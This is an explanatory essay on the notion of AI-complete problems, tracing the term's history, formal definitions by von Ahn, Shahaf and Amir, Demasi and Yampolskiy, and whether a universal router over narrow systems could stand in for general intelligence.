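# AI-complete problems, and whether a router over narrow systems can replace general intelligence

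## What does it mean to call a problem AI-complete?

A problem is AI-complete if solving it as well as a person can would take general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle, at human level, any cognitive task a person can, including unfamiliar ones. The term is informal, though it is modeled on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. People have applied it to language, vision, translation and many other tasks, usually to explain why progress on them was slow. The concept also bears on whether engineers who don't know how to build one system that does everything could instead build many that each do one thing, with a component that sends each request to the right one.

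Suppose someone has a Portuguese prescription for ciclosporin, which doctors prescribe after organ transplants and for severe psoriasis. They ask, in English, whether it is safe with grapefruit and how much a person of 64 kilograms should take. A translation program can put the Portuguese into English. A drug database contains the warning that grapefruit raises the level of ciclosporin in the blood, and a starting dose for psoriasis of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. A calculator multiplies that by 64 to get 160 milligrams a day. Together, these three programs cover the whole request, but something has to decide which program handles each part. It has to send the prescription to the translation program first, and use the calculator only after the database has supplied a dose. It also has to choose the psoriasis dose over the much higher one for transplant patients, even though the question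 doesn't mention an illness.

Whether this arrangement saves any work depends on how hard the deciding is compared with the rest. The term "AI-complete" is adapted from the vocabulary of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that compares how much work different problems take.

### Reductions, oracles and complete problems

In this vocabulary, a problem is a general question, and an instance is one case of it. For example, "put 7, 3, 9, 4 in order" is an instance of the problem "put a list of numbers in order". A program solves a problem only if it gets every instance right, which is stricter than the everyday sense of "solving".

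A reduction is a procedure that turns a solver for one problem into a solver for another with little extra computation. For example, a program that sorts lists can be used to find the smallest number in a list. Given 7, 3, 9, 4, it returns 3, 4, 7, 9, and the first entry is the minimum. This works for any list and adds only one step, so sorting is at least as hard as finding a minimum.

The reduction shows that sorting is at least as hard as finding a minimum, not that finding a minimum is hard. Finding a minimum is easier, since the smallest of 1,000 numbers takes 999 comparisons to find, while any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least 8,530 in the worst case. One minimum doesn't put a list in order, but a programmer could sort using only a minimum-finder, by calling it repeatedly and removing the number it returns each time. A looser kind of reduction, named after Alan Turing,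 allows such repeated calls as long as their number doesn't grow too fast with the size of the list.

Theorists often replace the solver with an oracle, an imagined black box that immediately answers any instance of one problem. This lets them focus on the conversion without knowing how to build the solver. For example, finding the smallest number in a list takes one query to a sorting oracle, which returns the list in ascending order with the answer first. Theorists use oracles to find out which other problems would become easy if a given problem could be solved instantly.

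A problem is hard for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The complete problems are thus the hardest in the class, and an efficient solution to any one of them gives an efficient solution to every problem in the class.

NP is the famous class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast procedure can check the evidence for a "yes". "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. One example is whether there is a round trip through twenty given cities that is shorter than 2,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route only takes addition, but finding one may be much harder, since twenty cities allow about 60 quadrillion round trips. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a certain problem in logic is NP-complete. After that, researchers could prove that a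 new problem in NP was complete by reducing a known NP-complete problem to it. Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems the next year. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

### The origin of the term

The term "AI-complete" is usually credited to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who was publishing from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1983. The standard reference for the credit is *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), a conference paper by John Mallery, a political scientist at the same laboratory, on whether AI could help the people who make foreign policy. In a footnote, Mallery calls natural language processing AI-complete because a full solution to it requires a full solution to artificial intelligence. He concluded that until such a solution existed, people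 would have to rewrite ordinary texts into sentences the machine could parse, though less and less as the programs improved.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mallery also uses the older term, classing a general form of planning as NP-complete and citing a proof by David Chapman. For natural language, he offers only the one sentence in the footnote, so "AI-complete" had very different support from the start, despite its similar name.

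Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier, in a doctoral dissertation about daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles. Mueller and Dyer (1985), in *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, argued that people daydream to rehearse plans, learn from failures, find new ideas and regulate their emotions. Their program DAYDREAMER generated imaginary scenarios with a planner that worked under relaxed constraints, and drew on a changing memory of past experiences. In the dissertation Mueller called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem", reasoning that a solution to any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others. Presumably he meant problems in their full, human-level form, since a chess program solves a problem in artificial intelligence but doesn't help solve the others.

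By 1991 the term was common enough to appear in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang that Eric Raymond edited. The entry places the term at MIT and Stanford, and defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence" and which is, "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are the Vision Problem, which is to build a system that sees as well as a human, and the Natural Language Problem, which is to build one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Both require human-level ability, so a machine that sees only well enough to read postcodes off envelopes does not solve the Vision Problem.

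The entry adds that such problems "may appear to be modular", but that every attempt to solve them up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The *AI-complete* entry in a later edition of the Jargon File has nearly the same wording, with 2003 in place of 1991.

### Systems that broke outside their domain

The pessimism came from experience with expert systems, the commercial success of the 1980s. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules of thumb and draws conclusions from them. Mallery says these systems usually had 300 to 15,000 rules, and that a moderately complex one usually took about two years to build. Builders spent much of that time interviewing specialists, because the specialists often could not say what rules they followed.

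These programs did well in what researchers called microworlds, small and clearly bounded parts of a field. Mallery describes the conditions this required. The programmers had to supply all the relevant knowledge in advance. The domain had to stay fixed, because each new rule could interact with the old ones in unforeseen ways. The program also needed what he calls search-control knowledge, to identify which rules and facts were relevant to the situation at hand. Without it, he argues, even complete knowledge of the domain is essentially useless, because the program spends all its effort on inferences that lead nowhere.

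Expert systems failed suddenly, with no means of recovery, in situations their programmers had not anticipated. Researchers called this brittleness. For example, if a patient had a fever from running a marathon in the heat, a program with excellent rules for diagnosing infections would look for an infection, while a nurse would notice the running shoes. People manage in new situations because they know roughly what the things around them are and why they are there, so they can tell when something is unusual. The programs lacked this background knowledge. Doctors therefore checked the programs' diagnoses before acting on them, and most of the successes came in commerce, where mistakes did little harm.

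People were surprised that fairly simple programs could reproduce a good deal of expertise, while common sense, which everybody has, remained "practically inscrutable" in Mallery's words. Programmers were irreverent about the programs' expertise. The Jargon File defines "ad-hockery" as the arbitrary assumptions inside certain programs, especially expert systems, that give an appearance of semi-intelligent behaviour.

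Programs for understanding text had the same trouble. Mallery describes a family of them, built by researchers at Yale and their followers, that relied on ready-made outlines of typical situations, such as a meal in a restaurant. When the input was newspaper text, a filter first discarded articles on other subjects and passed the rest to the parser. None of these programs had grown beyond a hand-built microworld. He concluded that it is harder to widen a deep, narrow system than to deepen a broad, shallow one, because every new domain demands its own knowledge and tricks. A decade of disappointing results supported his claim about narrow systems, but his claim about broad ones was mostly a prediction, and he conceded that few projects had tried starting broad.

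### Three claims under one label

Calling a task AI-complete can mean that it needs broad knowledge, that a solution to it would yield a solution to every other task, or only that no simple special-purpose method will solve it. People mix these three claims in conversation and in the early sources, but each claim needs different evidence.

A passage in Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) argues that understanding natural language requires encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system." Roman Yampolskiy quotes it in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) while collecting tasks that had been called AI-complete. The argument moves from what a system must know to everything it could then do. A champion of general-knowledge quizzes has broad knowledge but may still be hopeless at planning a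 journey or mending a bicycle. To justify the conclusion, Shapiro would need a reduction, an efficient way of turning every other task into a task of understanding language. There may be one, since people can put a great many problems into words, but the need for encyclopedic knowledge doesn't show that there is.

A problem can lack a simple method without being AI-complete. Forecasting the weather takes enormous simulations of the atmosphere, and no shortcut replaces them. But a system that forecast the weather perfectly could not translate a letter, and would not need to know what a letter is.

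The history of expert systems supports the claim that no simple method will do, at least for the methods people had tried by then. It is also some evidence that broad knowledge is needed, because the programs so often failed for lack of background knowledge. It is hardly any evidence that one solution would bring all the others, because repeated failure at two tasks doesn't show that success at one would carry over to the other. This third claim is the only one with the structure of NP-completeness, and later attempts at an exact definition begin with it.

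Most people use the term more loosely. The wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of advanced AI takes place, equates solving an AI-complete problem with creating artificial general intelligence, and adds that the term is usually a qualitative description of a problem's difficulty.

### Narrow systems and routers

The alternative to one general system is a collection of narrow systems, each competent only within a limited domain, such as chess or arithmetic. Expert systems were narrow, as are the calculator and the drug database in the prescription example. The translator is also narrow if it only has to handle prescriptions. General intelligence is not limited to a domain, and expert systems most clearly failed to meet the last part of its definition, which concerns unfamiliar tasks.

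A router reads a query and selects the system that will answer it. A component that also splits the query into parts, orders the steps and combines the results, as the prescription requires, is a controller. A router can be as simple as a program that sorts a bank's incoming messages among five departments. The filter on those newspaper articles was also a router, with only one choice to make. A universal router selects well for any query a person could pose.

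Building many narrow systems and a universal router would be no easier than building general intelligence, because the difficulty would move from the narrow systems to the router.

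## Can AI-completeness be defined as exactly as NP-completeness?

The claim that a universal router is as hard to build as general intelligence is a comparison of two problems' difficulty. Such comparisons are exact in complexity theory because theorists have fixed the class of problems and the kind of reduction allowed between them. Between 2003 and 2012, researchers made four attempts to do something similar for artificial intelligence. Each attempt needed a class to replace NP, and the researchers based it each time on what people can do.

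### Hardness by agreement

The first attempt at an exact definition came from computer security. A CAPTCHA is a test that most people pass and current programs fail, such as typing out a distorted word, and websites use it to block automated programs. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted a guarantee, like those in cryptography, that anyone who wrote a program that passed the test would also have solved an open problem in artificial intelligence, so they had to define such a problem.

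They define an AI problem as a triple, P = (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f gives the right answer to each instance as a string of bits. For distorted words, S contains the pictures, D gives the chance that each picture comes up, and f gives the word in the picture. People must also be able to do the task. For some fraction α of humans H, with α above zero, and for x drawn from D,

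Pr[H(x) = f(x)] > δ.

The definition requires that some share of humanity, however small, answer a randomly drawn instance correctly with a probability above δ. It sets no time limit, even if people would have to live for hundreds of years to finish.

A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it never runs for longer than τ and answers a random instance correctly with probability at least δ. A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution". For example, if δ is 0.9 and τ is one second, a program that reads 60% of the words instantly is not a solution, and neither is one that reads 95% of them but takes a minute on each.

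Von Ahn and colleagues defend including a vote among researchers in a mathematical definition by pointing out that cryptographers also rely on agreed assumptions, such as that nobody can factor 1,024-bit integers. They admit that their assumption is more questionable than the assumption that NP contains problems no fast program can solve, since many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They also saw no way to replace agreement with proof. Nobody can prove that no program passes the test, because the human brain passes it and they count the brain as a program.

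Their reductions, however, are exact. For example, one problem is to recover the original of an altered picture, and another is to name what the original shows. Someone with a program for the first can solve the second by recovering the picture and then computing its label. If the first program is right with probability δ in time τ, the second is right with probability at least δ in time τ + τ′, where τ′ is the time needed to compute the label. The probability can exceed δ because a program that recovers the wrong photograph of a cat will still answer "cat". So recovering pictures is at least as hard as naming what they show, in the same sense that sorting is at least as hard as finding a minimum.

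Von Ahn and colleagues did not go on to look for one problem to which all the others reduce, and they asked readers not to inspect the triple "with a philosophical eye".

### Dividing the work between a person and a machine

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) defines a human-assisted Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard model of a computer, a simple device that can run any program, and the human-assisted version can also put questions to a human oracle. Amir's motive is relevant to narrow systems. According to the University of Illinois, he thought researchers were missing the underlying computational issue by separating the elements of hard problems and solving each in isolation.

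In the simplest version, a person is a collection of yes-or-no problems:

H ⊆ {L : L ⊆ Σ*}.

Σ* is the set of all finite strings of symbols, and L is a language, meaning the set of strings for which the answer is "yes". For example, L might contain every description of a scene in which a chair hangs in mid-air. H is the collection of languages that this person can decide, and each question counts as one step, regardless of its length.

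Real people take time, make mistakes and work better for pay. Shahaf and Amir therefore have three variants, which Yampolskiy sets out, and in each of them every language comes with an extra term:

- In ⟨L, f⟩, f is a function that gives the answer time, so a question x of length |x| takes f(|x|) steps.
- In ⟨L, p⟩, p is the probability that the person answers correctly, and the probability of error is 1 − p.
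- In ⟨L, u⟩, u is a utility function, which represents the effect of a reward on performance.

In the variant with errors, more human effort can increase accuracy. If three people are each right with probability 0.9 and err independently, their majority vote is right with probability 0.972, but it takes three times as much effort as asking one person.

The complexity of an algorithm is then a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the person's share of the work and Φ_M is the machine's. Both depend on the input size, n. Theorists write them in a notation that ignores constant factors. Work that is O(n) grows in proportion to n, O(n²) roughly quadruples when n doubles, and O(1) does not grow.

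In the Turing test, for example, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person. A human-assisted machine can pass by forwarding the judge's sentences to its human oracle and sending back the replies. If the judge writes 20 sentences and the oracle remembers the conversation, the machine forwards 20 sentences and the person answers 20 times, so the machine's work and the person's work both grow in proportion to n.

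Now suppose the oracle forgets everything after each reply. With the judge's second sentence, the machine must resend the first sentence and the first reply, which makes three sentences. It sends five the third time, seven the fourth, and so on. These odd numbers add up to n², or 400 sentences for a conversation with 20 questions and 1,600 for one with 40. The person still answers only n times, which gives ⟨O(n), O(n²)⟩. If we also count the time the person spends reading, their total time grows to O(n²) too.

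A 2009 copy of Wikipedia's article on the subject lists the costs for this model:

| Task | Person's part | Machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed text | O(1) | polynomial in n |
| Classifying images, with less reliance on the person | O(log n) | O(n log n) |
| Classifying images, by the person only | O(n) | O(n) |
| Labelling images | O(n) | O(n) |
| Turing test, if the oracle remembers | O(n) | O(n) |
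| Turing test, if the oracle forgets | O(n) | O(n²) |
| Turing test, if the oracle forgets and reading takes time | O(n²) | O(n²) |

For printed text, the person does the same amount of work however long the text is. The person could identify one example of each letter in the typeface, and the machine could match the rest. The last three rows concern the same task, and the amount of work differs between them only because the assumptions about the oracle differ.

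### Problems that require human-level intelligence

Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, came closer to the structure of NP-completeness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In Yampolskiy's summary, they call a problem AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem. Everything else is non-AGI-bound and of no interest to researchers on AGI. In symbols, if B is the set of AGI-bound problems and X ≤ H means that X reduces to H, then

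H is AGI-hard when X ≤ H for every X in B.

It is hard to establish which problems belong to B. A theorist can show that a problem is in NP by giving a fast procedure that checks the evidence for a "yes". Showing that a problem is AGI-bound would require a proof that nothing short of human-level intelligence can solve it, which means ruling out every possible narrow program. Nobody knows how to do that for translation, which Demasi and colleagues give as an example of a hard problem. Informally, calling a task AI-complete already meant claiming that it requires general intelligence, and the definition makes that same claim the condition for membership in the class.

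### All human minds in one function

Yampolskiy avoids this by starting from what people can solve instead of what only people can solve. His human oracle is a single function that takes a string of symbols and returns another, as if a cooperative person were answering at a terminal. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human mind can do. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity.

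An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. Let A be the set of these problems. Let X ≤ₚ Y mean that a polynomial-time program converts X into Y, and let X ≤ₜ Y mean the looser kind of reduction, which allows repeated calls to a solver for Y. Then:

- C is AI-complete if C is in A, and X ≤ₚ C for every X in A.
- H is AI-hard if C ≤ₜ H for some AI-complete problem C.
- X is AI-easy if X ≤ₜ Y for some Y in A.

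An AI-complete problem is one that people can solve and to which every other problem they can solve reduces. An AI-hard problem is at least as hard, whether or not people can solve it. Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is programming in general, because a client can ask for a program that no human knows how to write. The name "AI-easy" is misleading because it only means "no harder than something people can do". Every AI problem reduces to itself, so every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy.

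Using these definitions, Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test is AI-complete because any question for the oracle could come up in the test. He then uses a further reduction to argue that question answering is also AI-complete.

The choice of oracle affects which tasks can be done. HumanBest can translate a Basque poem, but HumanAverage can't, because fewer than a million people speak Basque and the average gives most weight to people who don't. Averages also make little sense for many tasks. The mean of a billion guesses at the weight of an ox may be excellent, but translations of a poem can't be averaged. For such tasks, Yampolskiy suggests combining the crowd's answers in some other way.

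If HumanBest is asked about Basque tax law, it returns the answer of the right mind among eight billion, though its definition includes no method for finding that mind. An oracle doesn't need one because it is imaginary, but an engineer who wanted to build HumanBest out of separate minds would first have to build a universal router.

### When the reduction does all the work

A definition of AI-completeness modeled on NP-completeness is informative only if the program that performs the reduction is too weak to solve the problems it connects.

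Suppose someone reduces the problem "is this number even?" to the problem "is this list in ascending order?" Their program works out whether the number is even, then gives the list-checker the list 1, 2 if it is and 2, 1 if it isn't. The list-checker's answer is always the right answer to the original question, so the reduction is formally correct. But the program had solved the problem before it called the list-checker, so we learn nothing about lists. The claim that a waterfall plays chess has the same flaw, because whoever interprets the splashes as moves has to work out the moves themselves.

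The same trick works for all yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve. Each reduces to every other under polynomial-time reductions, except for the degenerate problems whose answer never varies. To compare problems in this class, theorists therefore use weaker reductions, such as ones that allow the program very little working memory. The trick doesn't work on NP-completeness as long as NP contains problems that no polynomial-time program can solve, as most theorists believe.

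The corresponding belief for AI problems, that no efficient program can do whatever a person can do, is much harder to hold. If such a program existed, a reduction could contain it. To reduce "is this a faithful translation of the poem?" to "is there a cat in this picture?", the reduction would use the program to check the translation, then output a photograph of a cat for "yes" or of a teapot for "no". Recognising cats would then be AI-complete, and so would deciding whether a position in noughts and crosses is a win.

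Yampolskiy's classes separate hard tasks from easy ones only if no efficient program can match people. Regan points out in *Human-Computer Complementarity* that Turing phrased his claims about machines that match human reasoning and behaviour without regard to complexity. A machine might be able to do everything a person does but take impractically long. However, the brain does these things in real time on about 20 watts, which suggests that a machine could be efficient too. AI researchers generally assume that an efficient program is possible, and they are trying to write it. If they succeeded, the formal category of AI-complete problems would grow to include nearly everything that people can do.

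A theorist could try to repair the definition by allowing only reductions that change nothing but the format of a question. Yampolskiy's reduction from question answering to speech understanding meets this condition, since ordinary text-to-speech software reads the question aloud and the speech-understanding oracle answers it. Because the software does none of the answering, the reduction shows something about the difficulty of speech understanding. Yampolskiy similarly limits the computer that assists the human oracle. A person can't interpret a video as a string of bits, so the computer may display it, but it may only help with such conversions. Otherwise, the oracle would combine human and computer abilities. Yampolskiy (2013) also adds another class, "C-Complete".

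Thin reductions would keep the definition from being trivial, but they make completeness much harder to prove. To show that question answering is complete, someone would have to turn every task that people can do into questions without doing any of the thinking. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as calling the notion worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything AI-complete. McCarthy made the remark in an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some" things. Anyone who could decide validity and also find the objects that such statements assert to exist could solve any problem they could write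 down in it.

For the ciclosporin prescription, though, writing the problem in logic takes most of the effort, because somebody has to notice what the question leaves out. A program that could do this for any question would already have much of the intelligence that the reduction should leave to the solver.

Shipman replied with a different objection. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide validity for every sentence. If people can compute only what machines can, no person can do it either, and the problem is AI-hard but not AI-complete. In this case, the formal terms do distinguish a task that people find hard from one they can't do.

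### Limited lives and different people

Complexity theory describes how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as inputs get longer without limit, but people can only read inputs of limited length. Someone who read four words a second for eighty years without sleeping would read about ten billion words. By the theory's standard, no person can solve even addition, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. If theorists keep only the instances short enough for people, each problem becomes a finite list of questions. A program could in principle answer them from a stored table, which would be absurdly large but would count as a constant-time solution.

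Yampolskiy argues that chess isn't AI-complete because a chessboard is too small to encode a long question. Each of its 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries less information than a 30-character message. A conversation can hold far more, but human memory and lifespans limit that too. Theorists get around the limit for chess by studying larger and larger boards. The equivalent for understanding a story is unclear, since a story ten times as long isn't necessarily harder to understand.

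Von Ahn and colleagues recognized that AI problems can't be made harder by increasing a size parameter, the way a cryptographer who fears that someone can factor 1,024-bit integers can switch to 2,048 bits. They repeat the test instead. If the best program passes a test 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chance to 1%, while a person who passes 95% of the time still gets through about 90% of the time. Repetition widens the gap between people and programs, but it doesn't make any single instance harder.

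What people can do also depends on how much time they have. In *AI-completeness*, posted to the same mailing list, Chow (2007) observed that translating a text or playing a game of go takes hours, while a great novel or first-rate mathematics takes years, and that people do some tasks best as a community. An oracle that must reply within an hour therefore solves a different set of problems from one that may take a decade. Shahaf and Amir's answer-time function can record this difference, but a theorist still has to choose the deadline.

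People also differ in what they can do. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that a colour-blind person may fail a test that others pass, and that only experiments can show what share of people passes. Whether a problem belongs to the class then depends partly on how many people can solve it and partly on when the question is asked, whereas membership in NP doesn't depend on what people can do. Reading Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, would not have been an AI problem in 1950, because nobody could do it. It became one in 1952, when Michael Ventris deciphered the script.

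### Counting the human help that remains

Shahaf and Amir's cost pairs withstand these objections better than the rest, because they are useful even if no problem is complete. They rank methods by how much human work each still needs. In the table, printed text needs a fixed amount of help, one method for classifying images needs an amount that grows very slowly, and a conversation needs help with every sentence. If a program one day did all these tasks alone, the human entry in each pair would correctly drop to zero, but Yampolskiy's classes would become meaningless.

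Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, also measure the human effort in an algorithm, using their Human Oracle Model, and compare several well-known systems in which people do part of the work. One system of this kind is Distributed Proofreaders, whose volunteers correct the errors that text-recognition software makes in scanned books. As the software improves, the volunteers have less to correct on each page, which a measure of human effort would show.

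Each pair, however, describes a method that somebody has found, so it shows only that a certain amount of help is enough. To show that the help is necessary, a theorist would have to prove that no efficient program could do without it, and von Ahn and colleagues' remark about the brain applies to that proof too. The pairs also don't always determine an order. One method for classifying images takes less human work than the other but more machine work, so which is cheaper depends on what people and machines cost. And tasks with the same pair need not be related. Labelling images and holding a conversation with a partner who remembers it both have the pair ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, but a system that only produces labels such as "dog" and "beach" can't hold a conversation.

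### Work since 2012

Later authors have mostly returned to the informal meaning. Kristina Šekrst argued in a 2020 book chapter that an efficient solution to AI-complete problems would not necessarily amount to artificial general intelligence, and that a lack of research on computational complexity was holding the field back. Her first point contradicts the Jargon File's use of the term but fits the formal definitions, under which a solver for one problem helps with another only after somebody has found the reduction. Sven Groppe and Sarika Jain kept the informal definition in a 2024 editorial and said that current systems solve only restricted versions of AI-complete problems. Their category is close to Demasi and colleagues' AGI-bound class, and it is just as hard to say what belongs in it.

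More recent formal work tries to define general intelligence itself. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a framework for measuring it against human cognition, without using reductions between problems. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines it relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Von Ahn and colleagues used nearly the same ingredients in 2003 for a single problem. Majumdar derives that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution, and that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose the property. A system could then count as general on this year's mixture of questions but not on a slightly different one.

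If this is right, "requires general intelligence" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how often each comes up. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reaches a similar view from the public debate, where some people claim that AGI has arrived and others that it is decades away, citing overlapping evidence. On this view, "AGI" has no single stable referent, and different ways of measuring it can lead to different conclusions.

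### How strictly "as hard as" can be meant

The claim that one problem is as hard as another can be strict when both problems are specified and somebody has written down the conversion between them. Recovering pictures is at least as hard as naming them, and understanding speech is at least as hard as answering written questions, because the extra program each conversion needs is simple and we can see what it contributes. These claims hold even if an efficient program can do everything people do. They rest on a particular conversion that anyone can inspect, whereas the formal definitions only require that some conversion exists.

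The claim that every human ability reduces to one task is not as strict as NP-completeness. It may be trivially true of almost any task if powerful reductions are allowed, but nobody has proved it for any task using only weak reductions.

Many people who make the claim probably mean something closer to a definition Chow offered at the start of the 2007 exchange. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it could also be used to build a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. The first solver itself might be useless for the second problem, which he noted differs from the usual notion of reduction. Noughts and crosses is clearly not AI-complete by this standard, since knowing how to build a perfect player is no help in building a mathematician. Chow's definition also explains why researchers care about the label, since they want to know which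 project would teach them how to do the rest. But "methods" has no mathematical definition, so a claim of this kind rests on experience and can't be proved.

The claim that a universal router is as hard to build as general intelligence can be strict only in the first way. Making it strict requires a program that uses little computation to turn the router into a solver for whatever people can do. It also requires carefully measuring how much of the work the program and the narrow systems do, rather than the router.

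## Why is human-level question answering considered AI-complete?

Question answering is the usual candidate for a task to which all others reduce, because people can phrase so many tasks as questions. Yampolskiy's proof that it is AI-complete uses the Turing test, in which the judge may ask about anything.

René Descartes saw in 1637 why that freedom matters. In a passage that the article *Turing test* quotes, he granted that a machine might utter words, or cry out when touched in a certain place, but denied that it could ever "reply appropriately to everything that may be said in its presence", as even the dullest person can.

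### From any problem to a question

Yampolskiy's argument has four steps:

1. Take any problem X that the human oracle can solve. Each instance of X is a string, and so is its solution.
2. Use the instance as the judge's question in a Turing test, and the human oracle's solution as the expected reply. A machine that passes the test gives that reply, so it solves X.
3. Suppose someone has an oracle for question answering. A simple program turns each of the judge's sentences into a question for this oracle and sends back whatever it returns. The replies are as good as a person's, so the program passes the Turing test.
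4. X therefore reduces to the Turing test, which reduces to question answering:

X ≤ₜ Turing test ≤ₜ question answering.

People can answer questions as well as people do, so question answering also belongs to the class of AI problems, and is therefore complete.

For example, let X be the problem of finding a clause in a contract that contradicts another. The judge pastes in a contract and asks for the clause, the question-answering oracle replies "clause 14", and the program passes this on. The program only copies text, so all the legal reasoning comes from the oracle. Yampolskiy imagines a complete Turing test, with one question from every problem that people can solve.

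Yampolskiy adds the condition that the judge's questions may refer to earlier ones. A judge might ask who composed *The Marriage of Figaro*, hear that it was Mozart, and then ask, "Did he outlive the man who wrote the words?" Nobody can answer the second question without having seen the first. If every question had to stand alone, he says, existing machines could solve the problem, such as Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

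Watson could answer isolated quiz clues, but the ability to handle references to earlier questions was only a small part of what it lacked. A program can make any question stand alone by putting the earlier conversation in front of it, as the human-assisted machine did for the oracle with no memory. Watson was also not built to answer stand-alone questions such as "Which clause of this contract contradicts another?" Quiz clues are easier mainly because they nearly always ask for the name of something.

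### What a free question can ask

Consider three questions that a judge could type into the same box:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide. What was too wide?
- What is wrong with this proof?

A program can answer a question about a country's capital by looking it up in a table. The table needs only a couple of hundred entries, and it will still be right next year unless a country moves its capital.

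The second needs some knowledge of sofas and doors. Replacing "wide" with "narrow" changes the answer from the sofa to the door, although the grammar stays the same. Someone could store this pair of answers too, but people can invent such sentences about any two objects, so a table would never be finished.

The third depends on the proof. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for over 350 years. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer checking the manuscript line by line and sending Wiles questions. One question exposed a gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. No table or library contained the answer to Katz's question, since nobody had noticed the gap before.

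All three take text as input and produce text as output. Someone can include a chess position in a question and ask for the best move, or include six people's diaries and ask for an hour when all of them are free. The request about the Portuguese prescription is also a single question, although answering it takes a translation, a search and a multiplication. If people can write down a task's input and output, they can pose the task as a question, so unrestricted question answering includes the written form of all such tasks.

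### An average person and the best of everyone

The second step of the proof requires that a machine that passes the Turing test solves the problem it is asked about. But to pass, the machine only has to give replies that a judge can't tell from a person's, and people often don't know the answer. The sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper includes two convincingly human replies that don't solve the problem. When the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The witness also takes about half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gives a total that is 100 too low.

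A machine could still pass if it answered the question about Wiles's proof with "Sorry, I did law," but that machine would be useless for checking proofs.

The proof works differently for Yampolskiy's two human oracles. If a machine only has to match HumanAverage, the average of all minds, then passing the test doesn't show that it can solve problems few people can solve, such as checking a proof in number theory. A machine that has to match HumanBest, the union of all minds, must answer all of these correctly, and a judge would identify it at once because no one person can translate Basque and Tamil and also find the gap in Wiles's proof. Yampolskiy doesn't say in the proof which oracle he means, though elsewhere in the paper he describes a passing reply as one that the judge can't distinguish from an average human's.

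Yampolskiy's later paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), illustrates the difference with an imagined company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913, and it fails. The company replies that most people can't do that either. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test covers only human-level ability in human domains, and that one person can learn only a small part of what people collectively know. People can't easily transfer their abilities to one another, so no individual has all the abilities that HumanBest combines.

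The proof is simpler and more secure without the Turing test. Suppose the question-answering oracle must give the answer that HumanBest would give. An instance of X is already a string, so to reduce X to question answering, a program only has to send the instance to the oracle with a sentence explaining the task and return the answer.

The result is also close to a definition. The class contains every problem that HumanBest can solve in writing, and unrestricted question answering consists of those same problems, so each of them reduces to it. The result leaves out whatever people do before a task is in writing. The nurse who noticed the marathon runner's shoes was not given a question that mentioned them, and anyone who wrote such a question would already have made the diagnosis easy. So the claim is well supported for tasks that arrive as text, but for other human abilities it depends on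 how much of the thinking goes into writing the question.

### What judges ask in practice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that Turing proposed his game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. In the original game, a man pretends to be a woman, and a judge exchanges messages with him and a real woman to decide which is which. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) distinguishes this prediction, which people often quote as the pass mark, from the test's criterion.

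The largest trial was an online game with over 1.5 million players, who each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. According to *Who are you?*, players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

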